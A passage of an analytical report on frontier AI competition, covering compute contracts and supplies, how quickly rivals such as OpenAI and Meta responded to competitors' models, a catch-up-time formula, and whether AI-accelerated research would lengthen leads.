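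Google was selling compute to Anthropic, a direct competitor. SemiAnalysis noted that Google had trained Gemini 3 and Anthropic had trained Claude Opus 4.5 on TPUs, when both models were among the best available. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *Google’s Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* reported that Google's researchers had to queue for compute. The Next Web's account of the report links the shortage to some researchers leaving for start-ups. Google did not dispute the queueing but said the whole industry was short of compute.

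Kan, Brookhart and colleagues argued in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (August 2026) that Google could not undo these sales. A developer with more chips than it needs can rent them out on terms that let it take them back for its own researchers, as they believe Meta and SpaceX do. Google, they wrote, had instead committed computing power to its fiercest competitors under long contracts, "without any hope of ever returning it to DeepMind". They estimated that more than 20% of all TPUs shipped from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027 would go directly to Anthropic. This estimate excludes the hundreds of thousands of TPUs that Anthropic rents through Google's cloud. Kan and colleagues put Google's chances of regaining the lead at essentially zero.

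Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave a different account in an interview published on 20 October. According to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026), he said that DeepMind's frontier research has first claim on capacity and that Google plans its infrastructure two to three years ahead.

Both accounts can be true, because Google can give DeepMind first claim only on chips it has not already promised to someone else. With a planning period of two to three years, a decision in late 2026 to favour DeepMind would mostly affect 2028 and 2029.

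The evidence that Google lost its position because of the sales is weaker. Google's finance chief said that around half of its AI computing served cloud customers in 2025, which left the other half for internal use. Some of the cloud computing also ran Gemini for businesses. Kan and colleagues also blamed departing researchers and slow decisions. Google was back in the top group by November, so either it had enough chips left or it had fallen behind mainly for other reasons.

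### How quickly other contracts delivered

The wait between signing and first use depends mainly on whether the data centre already exists.

| Buyer | Supplier | Signed or announced | First use | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google | October 2025 | 2026 | Up to 1 million chips, over 1 GW |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | November 2025 | November 2026 | About 1 GW |
| Anthropic | Google and Broadcom | April 2026 | 2027 | 3.5 GW |
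| Anthropic | Amazon | April 2026 | May 2026 | Up to 5 GW |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | May 2026 | May 2026 | Over 300 MW at first |
| Anthropic | TeraWulf | By July 2026 | 2027 | 401 MW |
| OpenAI | Oracle | July 2025 | Mostly from 2027 | 4.5 GW |
| OpenAI | AMD | October 2025 | Second half of 2026 | 6 GW |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | October 2025 | Already a supplier | $250 billion |
| OpenAI | Amazon | November 2025 | November 2025 | $38 billion over seven years |

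For Anthropic's contracts with Microsoft and Amazon, first use means the start of the period that the minimum payment covers. The size of the Amazon contract comes from Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). The OpenAI rows show the terms the companies or the press first gave, which later negotiations may have changed. AMD sells chips to OpenAI, which still needs data centres to put them in.

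SpaceX could deliver quickly because Colossus 1, its data centre in Memphis, was already running. Anthropic's compute chief, Tom Brown, wrote in May 2026 that Claude would start running there "in the next few days", according to Techopedia. Verdict reports that Anthropic paid reduced fees in May and June while the capacity ramped up. The original price was $1.25 billion a month, but by October Anthropic had agreed to take more capacity and expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December as a result.

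Getting compute this quickly is expensive. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, about half its total compute bill. It disclosed that this compute cost significantly more than comparable capacity under long contracts. Its compute costs rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic did not name the supplier, but Cape Fear Advisors points out that SpaceX earned almost exactly the same amount from one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. A developer can therefore fix a shortage in weeks if another company has idle chips and is willing to supply a competitor.

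### How much compute each developer has

Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 and 2025, in H100-equivalents, show how quickly the developers' supplies grew. The ranges are 90% intervals.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Range for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
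| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Over 100,000 | 1.0 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |

SpaceXAI was probably fifth. Anthropic's compute supply grew 5.7-fold in 2025 and OpenAI's grew 4.5-fold. The estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI had an interest in making that number look small. Epoch AI's separate estimate for two Amazon sites suggests that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents there alone, so a total above a million is plausible.

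#### When would Anthropic catch up in compute?

If compute grows in line with spending, at Epoch AI's rates of fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, the ratio between the two companies falls by a factor of 4/3 each year:

years to draw level = ln(OpenAI ÷ Anthropic) / ln(4/3)

| Starting point | OpenAI ÷ Anthropic | Years to draw level | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute at the end of 2025 | 1.46 | 1.3 | Spring 2027 |
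| Spending in 2025 | 2.4 | 3.0 | Mid-2028 |
| Spending rate in the third quarter of 2026 | 1.4 | 1.1 | Autumn 2027 |

The second row uses reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion for OpenAI and $6.8 billion for Anthropic. It gives a much later date, perhaps because most of Anthropic's growth came late in the year or because it paid less per unit of computing. The third row compares Anthropic's actual spending with OpenAI's plan, reported by Epoch AI, to spend about $50 billion in 2026. If spending triples during the year, that plan implies a yearly rate of about $55 billion in August.

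Small changes in growth rates make a large difference to how long the gap takes to close. If OpenAI's spending grew 3.5-fold a year instead of threefold, the first row would give 2.8 years instead of 1.3. If Anthropic's growth slowed to threefold, the gap would never close.

Neither rate is likely to last long. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach a yearly rate of about $630 billion by the third quarter of 2028. Epoch AI puts the whole industry's capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. World computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold in the past year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so developers that grow faster must take a larger share of it. OpenAI's plans also imply a slowdown. It told investors that it intends to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025, or growth of about 1.7-fold a year. Newer chips do more computing per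 gigawatt, but probably not enough to keep OpenAI's computing power growing threefold a year.

### What limits a rival that wants the same contracts

A rival that decides today to match a large contract depends on factories already at their limits. Epoch AI found that the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit. Producing more processors would not have helped much. Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix make nearly all high-bandwidth memory.

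Installing chips usually takes one and a half to six months after they leave the factory. Epoch AI estimates that about 30% of the AI chips Google owned at the end of 2025 were not yet running. The rival also needs buildings and power. Anthropic's lease with TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner, was on record by July 2026, but TeraWulf will deliver the 401 megawatts in stages across 2027 and 2028, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

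Suppliers and lenders must also trust the developer to keep paying for years. Epoch AI found that some of Anthropic's capacity was financed with about $35 billion of debt for TPU systems and $15.2 billion for data centres. If the payments stop, Broadcom will support much of the TPU debt, and Google will support the data-centre debt. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit for a developer with such backing. A rival without it would probably pay more or wait longer.

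Even Anthropic's credit is costly and conditional. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the interest on these notes compounds. Some of Anthropic's suppliers also depend on lenders. Nscale only has to make its "best efforts" to find financing, and $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, another cloud company, lapses if Lambda cannot secure a lease.

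### The risk of buying too much

Anthropic is bound to its compute suppliers for years, but many of its customers can leave at any time. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that businesses paying by use supplied about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. In June, Anthropic had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future sales. If revenue stayed at the third quarter's level, Anthropic would bring in $68 billion over the next year, less than the $70.7 billion due to suppliers. Its $146.7 billion in cash, investments and unused credit would cover that bill about twice, so a fall in demand would probably take a year or two to force large cuts.

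Buying too little is also risky. In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accused unnamed rivals of "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, replied that Anthropic would probably suffer for underestimating demand. Anthropic did have to make the expensive short-term purchases, but it was still level with OpenAI on the Epoch Capabilities Index by November. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's restraint had appealed to investors, while demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened. A developer with too little compute can rent more at a high price as long as someone has capacity, whereas one with too many long contracts has to find other users for the chips or keep paying for them.

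### Does more compute buy a higher rank?

Compute appears to affect which developers can compete for first place more than which of them holds it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had the largest estimated supplies at the end of 2025, and they are the only companies known to have led the Epoch Capabilities Index since GPT-4's release. Meta may have had nearly as much compute as Anthropic but did not lead. The link between compute and leading does not prove that the compute came before the success, because success also brings in money for chips.

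Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ operations, a small amount for a company of its size. An H100 working at 35% of its rated 8-bit speed performs about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so Anthropic's supply at the end of 2025 could in principle have done 10²⁶ in about a day and a half. Higher-precision arithmetic might double the time. Anthropic evidently did not need its large contracts mainly for the final training of these models.

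Most of the compute went to other research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026. Experiments, failed runs and data generation use research compute and help a developer find the methods that make a small final run sufficient. The statement about 10²⁶ operations is therefore good evidence against ranking developers by the size of their largest training runs, but weak evidence against the value of compute in general.

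OpenAI's lead also shrinks if only research compute counts. In 2025, OpenAI used half of its supply for research, or roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents. If Anthropic used 70% of its supply for research, that was about 830,000. OpenAI would then have led by less than 10% in research compute, compared with 46% in total compute.

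## Estimating how fast a rival can respond

OpenAI answered Google's Gemini 3 Pro in 23 days. Meta took a year to replace Llama 4, which had disappointed its users. Both companies had plenty of money and chips, but OpenAI had a nearly finished model in reserve, while Meta first had to rebuild its research team and training software. An estimate of how fast a rival can respond should therefore start with whether it has a nearly finished model and, if not, whether its research team and training software are ready to produce one.

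### The procedure

A forecaster lists the rival's possible responses, uses past cases to estimate how long each would take, and identifies the slowest input each one needs. Finally, the forecaster judges whether the rival has noticed the advance, wants to respond, and is free to do so.

| Possible answer | Likely time | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Release a reserve model | Days to a month | OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after declaring a "code red" |
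| Retrain an existing model | One to four months | OpenAI and Anthropic release new versions every 28 to 111 days |
| Pretrain a new model | Roughly four to nine months | Google released Gemini 3 Pro eight months after Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Hire and rebuild a team | About a year | Meta released Muse Spark a year after Llama 4 |
| Build a data centre | One to three years | Construction records |

A rival will usually start several of these at once and release whatever is ready first. Each row assumes the rival already has what the rows below it provide. For example, a company cannot pretrain a leading model in six months without a capable team and enough chips.

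Pretraining time is the least certain part of the estimate, because companies seldom disclose when they begin work on a new base model. Google may have started on Gemini 3 before it released Gemini 2.5. Testing can also add months, as it did for GPT-4, which OpenAI released about seven months after training it.

For retraining, the release dates and scores in Epoch AI's June 2026 table are a better guide.

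| Developer | Models | Days between releases | Average ECI gain per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 28 to 98 | 1.7 points |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.8 | 42 to 111 | 3.0 points |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 Thinking to K2.6 | 82 to 83 | 2.7 points |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 to GLM-5.2 | 55 to 70 | 3.1 points |

OpenAI gained about 1.0 point a month over this series, and Anthropic gained about 1.2. At either pace, a rival six points behind would need five to six months to reach the leader's present score.

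The intervals show how soon a developer's next model may appear, but not how long a model takes to make, because companies work on several at once. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 only 28 days after GPT-5.1, but had been building it for months. Some of these releases may also belong in the pretraining row, because we can't tell from a version number whether a company retrained an old base model or pretrained a new one.

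#### When the rival has to copy something new

If a rival needs a method it doesn't yet have in order to respond, research on older industries gives a rough starting point. For products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery, imitators took an average of 70% as long as the innovator. Mansfield explains in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that he and his colleagues counted from the start of applied research to the day the product went on sale.

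Imitation times varied widely around this average. For about half of the products, the imitator took either less than 40% of the innovator's time or longer than the innovator. At these ratios, if a leader spent ten months on a method, a rival would need seven months on average, with about an even chance of needing either less than four or more than ten.

For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had know-how from related products that no patent disclosed. Patents were a weak barrier. They raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11%, and rivals copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years. Mansfield had no data on software, and he relied on the innovators' estimates for 14 of the 48 products because nobody had copied them yet. But the finding about know-how fits AI well, since Meta had DeepSeek's published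 recipe for reasoning models for over a year before it released a reasoning model of its own.

#### Adding steps and taking the longest

A rival can prepare data, chips and methods at the same time, so adding together the time each one takes is a common error that makes rivals look slower than they are. The times do add up when one step has to wait for another. If a company needs three months to hire a research head, and that person then needs six months to rebuild the training software, the work takes nine months. Chips that arrive in the sixth month cause no delay, and paying extra to get them in the third month would not make the work finish sooner.

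The forecaster therefore adds the steps within each chain, takes the longest chain, and adds the time for training and testing.

### Whether the rival will respond at all

A company that could respond in a month may choose not to. Business researchers have studied this choice for decades with the awareness-motivation-capability framework. Chen's 2005 teaching note, *Competitive Dynamics*, uses it to predict responses for one move and one pair of companies at a time. *A Competition Cheat Sheet for Entrepreneurs*, from Smith School of Business, says a rival is likely to respond when it is aware of the move, motivated to respond, and able to do so.

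| Condition | Signs that an AI developer meets it | Signs that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Its managers discuss the rival's model, or it redirects staff | The rival's advance is an unpublished method |
| Motivation | It is losing users or contracts in its main market | The advance is in a field where it sells little |
| Capability | It has a reserve model, free chips and a working team | It has promised its chips to customers, or cannot buy enough |

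Looking at pairs of companies is useful because a release can threaten one rival and barely affect another. A better programming model takes business customers from OpenAI and Anthropic but harms Meta little, since most of Meta's users come for social media.

Chen and two colleagues tested a version of the framework in *Competitive tension* (2007) by asking managers and others in the industry which competitors a company was likely to act against. The answers depended on the rival's relative size, how often it attacked and its ability to fight back, and these factors also influenced one another. The study is limited because it measured perceptions, but managers act on perceptions too. OpenAI's code red, for example, turned out to be a response to a threat that its chief executive had overestimated.

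Chen, Tribbitt and colleagues argue in *Does Rivals' Innovation Matter?* (2017) that a rival's heavy spending on research makes a company more aware of the threat and leads it to launch more products. They expect the effect to depend on the two companies' relative size and performance and on how similar their strategies are. In AI, however, Raman and colleagues found that a stronger rival on Arena did not predict a stronger new model, so a developer may be unable to respond faster even if it wants to.

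The framework gives little guidance on timing, but a forecaster can combine it with the durations above. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a rival has noticed an advance, an 80% chance that it then wants to respond, and a 60% chance that it could do so within three months. The chance of a response within three months is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 46%, compared with the 60% a forecaster would estimate from capability alone.

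Rivals are usually aware of an advance after a public release, because they can test the model the same day. They may not know about hidden advances, such as the faster fall in pretraining loss that OpenAI disclosed only after nine months. For Chinese developers, the obstacle is usually capability, since they have far fewer chips. Anthropic wants the United States to preserve that gap.

### OpenAI's answer to Gemini 3 Pro

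| Date | Event | Days after Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 | −5 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google releases Gemini 3 Pro | 0 |
| 1 December 2025 | Sam Altman declares a code red | 13 |
| 5 December 2025 | The Verge reports that OpenAI has brought GPT-5.2 forward | 17 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 | 23 |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Codex | 79 |

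OpenAI took much longer than the 23 days to build GPT-5.2. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the company had been building the model "for many months". Test customers, including the legal start-up Harvey and the software company Notion, had already used it for "several weeks" before the release. If that means at least three weeks, they had it by 20 November, two days after Gemini 3 Pro came out. OpenAI had therefore finished a usable version well before the code red, and probably at about the time of Google's release.

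Simo had a reason to deny that OpenAI had rushed the model out in a panic, but press reports agree that the model already existed. Sun (2025) relays The Verge's report that OpenAI had planned the release for later in December, then moved it up to the 9th. The release slipped to the 11th, so the code red sped it up by at most about 20 days. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* (2025) adds that some employees apparently wanted to delay the release to improve the model further. A company that releases a reserve model early may have to accept a weaker one.

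Under the code red, OpenAI also postponed work on advertising and AI agents and moved resources to ChatGPT. Goldman (2025) recalls that Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier. OpenAI's was much shorter. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reports that the damage was smaller than Altman had feared and that OpenAI expected to end the code red in January.

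#### Did it restore OpenAI's position?

In Epoch AI's June 2026 scores, GPT-5.2 leads Gemini 3 Pro by 153.75 to 153.43. Their uncertainty intervals overlap almost completely, and the first scores after GPT-5.2's release had put Google ahead. GPT-5.2 Pro, a more expensive version released on the same day, scored 154.72. The scores support the conclusion that OpenAI caught up with Google, but not that it clearly regained the lead.

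Other tests also gave mixed results. On GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work, GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, compared with 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. But the two models tied at 62 on Artificial Analysis' index of programming tests, according to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*.

An outsider who looked only at released models would have greatly overestimated how long OpenAI would need to respond. On 18 November, OpenAI's best public model, GPT-5 Pro, was almost three points behind Gemini 3 Pro. At the frontier's pace of 1.33 points a month, closing that gap would have taken more than two months, but OpenAI had already closed it internally.

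A company can release a reserve model only once, though. If Google had released something much better on 12 December, OpenAI's next general response might have taken until February, when GPT-5.3 Codex came out. The 56 days between OpenAI's two releases are a better guide to how long a second response would take than the 23 days the first one took. OpenAI can evidently manage this pace in more than one market. Axios wrote that by the spring of 2026, its programming agent Codex had "rapidly closed the gap" with Anthropic's Claude Code.

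### Meta's year between Llama 4 and Muse Spark

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, and its weak reception showed that the company's problem was not limited to one model. Meta admitted that some of the published test results came from special versions it had not released. In June, it paid $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. The unit released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026.

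Roughly three months of the year went to decisions and recruitment, and nine to rebuilding. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the company changed the model's architecture, training procedure and data selection. It also built new software for large-scale reinforcement learning, which is prone to instability, and worked with more than 1,000 physicians on medical training data. Meta called this its fastest development cycle so far. It kept the first model small to test the changes before using far more compute on a large one.

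The cost of Muse Spark is hard to total. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, reports that Meta made pay offers in the hundreds of millions of dollars, including shares, and committed hundreds of billions to computing infrastructure. Most of that infrastructure will serve later models and other Meta products, so counting all of it would overstate the cost of Muse Spark.

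Methods and staff probably took Meta longer to put in place than chips. It already had more than 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that Llama 4 Maverick took only 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) reports that employees felt "whiplashed" by the reorganisation, and in March 2026 Meta created another AI engineering group outside Wang's unit.

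| | Llama 4 Maverick | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|
| ECI score | 133.04 | 154.57 |
| Best score at the time | 144.92 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 157.91 (GPT-5.4 Pro) |
| Gap | 11.9 points | 3.3 points |
| Calendar lag | About 7 to 9 months | About 4 to 5 months |

Meta gained 21.5 points in a year, while the frontier gained 13. Fifteen days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the gap widened again to 6.7 points. Meta had therefore rejoined the close followers but had not taken the lead.

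Better methods explain a large part of the gain. Meta claims that its new pretraining recipe needs less than a tenth of the compute that Llama 4 Maverick's did to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that a tenfold saving corresponds to about nine ECI points. The other 12 or so could have come from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute. This split is rough because the conversion from compute to ECI points is based on older models that did not reason before answering.

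Muse Spark's overall score also hides some weaknesses. It beat its main rivals on a hard set of medical questions, but *Life After Llama* found that it fell short in programming and in agent tasks with many steps. A business buying programming agents would have judged Meta's response incomplete, and Meta acknowledged these weaknesses.

Meta's second response came much faster. It released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July 2026, three months after the first version, and claimed that the model outperformed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A forecaster who still expected Meta to take a year would have been off by nine months. Once a company has rebuilt its team and software, forecasters should move it from the fourth row of the procedure's table to the second.

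### Gan's formula for catch-up time

Case studies show how long particular responses took, but not how a follower's speed changes as it gets closer to the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, presents a simple model of this. Gan developed it to study how long countries would have to react if one of them secretly broke an agreement to pause AI development, but the mathematics applies equally to companies.

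A follower makes progress in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount a each month. Diffusion also closes a share δ of the gap G between the two developers, because there is more to learn from a leader that is further ahead:

follower's speed = a + δG

Suppose the leader stops advancing when the gap is G₀. The gap then shrinks at the follower's speed:

change in G per month = −(a + δG)

The right-hand side equals −δ × (G + a/δ). So the quantity G + a/δ loses a constant share of itself per unit of time, just as a radioactive material does, and after t months:

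G + a/δ = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt)

The follower has caught up when G is zero. Setting G to zero and solving for the time gives the formula:

catch-up time = ln(1 + δG₀/a) / δ

#### Why six months behind can mean 12 months to catch up

Before the leader stopped, the follower was keeping pace, so both moved at a speed of a + δG₀. The calendar lag is the gap divided by that speed, or G₀/(a + δG₀). Writing u for δG₀/a, the ratio of diffusion to own research, gives:

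catch-up time / calendar lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

If u is close to zero, the ratio of catch-up time to lag is 1, so the follower needs six months to make up a six-month lag. If catching up takes 12 months instead, the ratio is 2 and u must be about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies u/(1 + u), or 80%, of the follower's progress at the moment the leader stops.

At 1.33 ECI points a month, a six-month lag is eight points. The follower gets 0.27 of those monthly points from its own research and 1.06 from diffusion.

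| Months after the leader stops | Remaining gap | Follower's speed per month | Share from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 points | 1.33 points | 80% |
| 3 | 4.7 points | 0.90 points | 70% |
| 6 | 2.5 points | 0.60 points | 55% |
| 9 | 1.0 point | 0.40 points | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 0.27 points | 0% |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months, but it then has little left to copy and must do most of the remaining work itself. This is one reason a follower that looks close can take a long time to catch up.

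If the leader slows down without stopping, the same equation implies that the gap settles at (leader's speed − a)/δ, where both developers move at the same speed. If the leader in the table dropped to half its former speed, the gap would shrink from eight points to about three and stay there. The follower overtakes only if the leader's speed falls below a, the speed of the follower's own research. The nearly constant gap of seven or eight points between open and closed models is consistent with this equation, but also with other explanations.

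#### The inputs are assumptions

Gan took both the 12-month catch-up time and the six-month lag from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development, and then calculated how much diffusion would make the two figures consistent. The resulting 80% is only as reliable as those assumptions. With the same 12-month catch-up time, a four-month lag would imply 94% and an eight-month lag 58%. Nobody has directly measured this share for any developer.

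The period when GPT-4 dominated is the closest thing to a test of the formula, because OpenAI's best public score hardly moved for almost a year. Claude 2, released in July 2023, was about 6.5 points behind GPT-4, and Anthropic passed GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus less than eight months later. This gives one example of a catch-up time, but it cannot confirm the formula because the index does not go back far enough to show Claude 2's calendar lag. OpenAI also kept most of GPT-4's methods secret, so they may have spread to rivals unusually slowly.

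#### Why a follower with the leader's compute needs only 4.4 months

In his full calibration, Gan lets research speed up as compute grows and models improve. Under these assumptions, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. The follower's own research is equal to what a developer could do with 1.7% of the leader's compute.

A rival that is six months behind the leader but has as much compute would need only 4.4 months to reach the leader's present level, even if it learned nothing from the leader. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research capacity, which grows with the square root of compute, doubles every year. The leader's research capacity therefore rose from 71% to 100% of its present level over the last six months. The rival would make the same progress faster because its capacity would start at 100% and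 rise to 129%.

For a follower that relies entirely on its own research, Gan gives this formula:

catch-up time = ln(1 + (1 − e^(−γL))/κ) / γ

Here L is the lag in months, γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity (0.058) and κ is the follower's capacity relative to the leader's. A follower with a quarter of the leader's compute has half its research capacity, so κ is 0.5. The formula gives these times for a six-month lag:

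| Follower's compute relative to the leader's | Catch-up time without diffusion |
|---|---|
| Equal | 4.4 months |
| Two thirds | 5.3 months |
| Half | 6.0 months |
| A quarter | 8.0 months |
| A tenth | 11.3 months |

The upper rows are more realistic than the 12-month scenario for rivalry between the largest American developers. Anthropic had about two thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, so it belongs in the second row. A Chinese developer with a small share of the leader's chips is closer to the follower in that scenario and depends more on diffusion.

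In the full calibration, halving the rate of diffusion through secrecy would raise the catch-up time only from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter would raise it to 13.5. These figures share the weakness of the scenario they come from, and the model also leaves out reserve models and assumes that progress is smooth, so it is best used to check whether an estimate of catch-up time is plausible.

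### Worked example: a rival five points behind

Suppose a leader releases a model in January that scores five ECI points more than a rival's best public model. The rival has a reserve model three points better than its public one and is planning a successor that would be eight points better. The successor requires a new dataset, which will be ready in three months, and chips that arrive in five. Training and testing will then take two more months.

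| Way of estimating | Result |
|---|---|
| Treat the calendar lag as catch-up time | The rival draws level in 3.8 months |
| Ignore the reserve model | The rival's first answer comes after 7 months |
| Add up all the inputs | The successor comes after 10 months |
| Use the procedure | A partial answer comes within a month and the successor after 7 months |

The 3.8-month lag is the five-point gap divided by the leader's pace of 1.33 points a month, so it does not reflect the rival's plans. The reserve model narrows the gap to two points within weeks, which may be enough to keep customers who were thinking of leaving. The successor passes the January model by three points in August.

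By then the leader will probably have improved further. If it keeps gaining 1.33 points a month, it will be more than nine points above its January model, and the rival, despite having responded to that model, will trail by about six points, slightly more than at the start.

The estimate also assumes that the rival is willing and free to act. If it has promised the new chips to customers and has to wait nine months for more, the successor comes after 11 months instead of seven. If its managers spend three months deciding what to do, as Meta's did, and only then order the data and chips, the successor comes after ten months.

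## Judging whether AI-run research would make leads last longer

The response times above come from years in which people did most AI research. AI now does a growing share of it, so past turnover may be a poor guide to future turnover. A developer with a slightly better model could use it to improve faster than its rivals, widening its lead with each new model. By December 2026 there was good evidence that AI had sped up research at Anthropic, but the gap between the top two developers had not widened.

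### How a small lead could grow

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), of the research group Forethought, divides the feedback loop into three stages. More capable models supply more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable models. If the loop is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed stock of chips. He concluded from METR's November report that the first stage was much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate gain in capability had brought a large gain in labour. He became only slightly more confident about the second stage, where a shortage of compute for experiments could still hold research back.

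The AI Futures Project expects the loop to matter soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI. They think METR's findings imply that AI has sped up progress about 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, they had estimated the chance of such a speedup by November at below 4%, even with their most aggressive model.

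Both groups write mainly about the pace of progress, not about which company leads. Faster progress lengthens a lead only if several other things are true:

- The leader's researchers use a better model than rivals have.
- A few points of capability make a real difference to the speed of research.
- Rivals learn the leader's methods more slowly than the leader finds new ones.
- Rivals cannot make up for a weaker model with more chips.

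The first is at least partly true already. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who notes that AI companies have stronger models than they sell and run their models with something like 10,000 times more compute than the public does. A developer could therefore keep an advantage over its customers even if it released every model immediately, but not over a rival with as many chips.

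### Why rivals could keep up

Research needs compute as well as labour, which limits the value of a better AI researcher. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must speed up researchers' own work to double the overall pace of progress. Part of that progress comes from growth in compute, which has not sped up, so methods must improve two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so labour must grow four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold in their own work.

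The same square root applies to a race between two companies. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by ten at the leader and by five at a rival. With equal compute, the leader finds new methods about 1.4 times as fast. A rival with twice as much compute for experiments would cancel that advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic probably had similar amounts of research compute at the end of 2025, so neither could cancel the other's advantage this way, and Chinese developers have far too few chips to do so.

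The amount of code written is an even worse guide to research speed. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. If programming took half of a researcher's time and nothing else sped up, making programming instant would only double the researcher's output.

Diminishing returns may favour followers. Cotra points out that each new method takes more work to find, so AI has to help researchers more and more just to keep progress at its new pace. The leader meets this problem first, while its rivals can still learn ideas it has already found. How much they learn depends on secrecy. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the extreme case in which every developer publishes its findings at once and nobody can get ahead. Real developers publish late and keep some research private. Theft could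 have a similar effect to publication, and Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the weights.

AI progress accelerated when reasoning models arrived in 2024, but leads did not last longer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of the acceleration in three of four measures of capability. The leading developer then changed more often than it had in the GPT-4 period, because rivals learned the new method within months. This is a weak precedent for AI-run research, since reasoning models in 2024 did little to help their makers build the next ones.

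Faster progress also shortens leads in calendar time. If every developer doubled its pace, the same gap in points would equal half as many months.

### Worked example: a three-month lead

Suppose two developers have equal compute and staff, and one leads by 5.7 ECI points, which is three months at the frontier's pace in mid-2026. Each makes 1.9 points of progress a month from its own research. The leader gains an additional f points a month for every point of its lead, because it has a better AI researcher. The follower gains an additional δ points a month for every point it is behind, through diffusion. The gap G then follows a simple equation:

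change in G per month = (f − δ) × G

The gap grows if f is larger than δ and shrinks if it is smaller.

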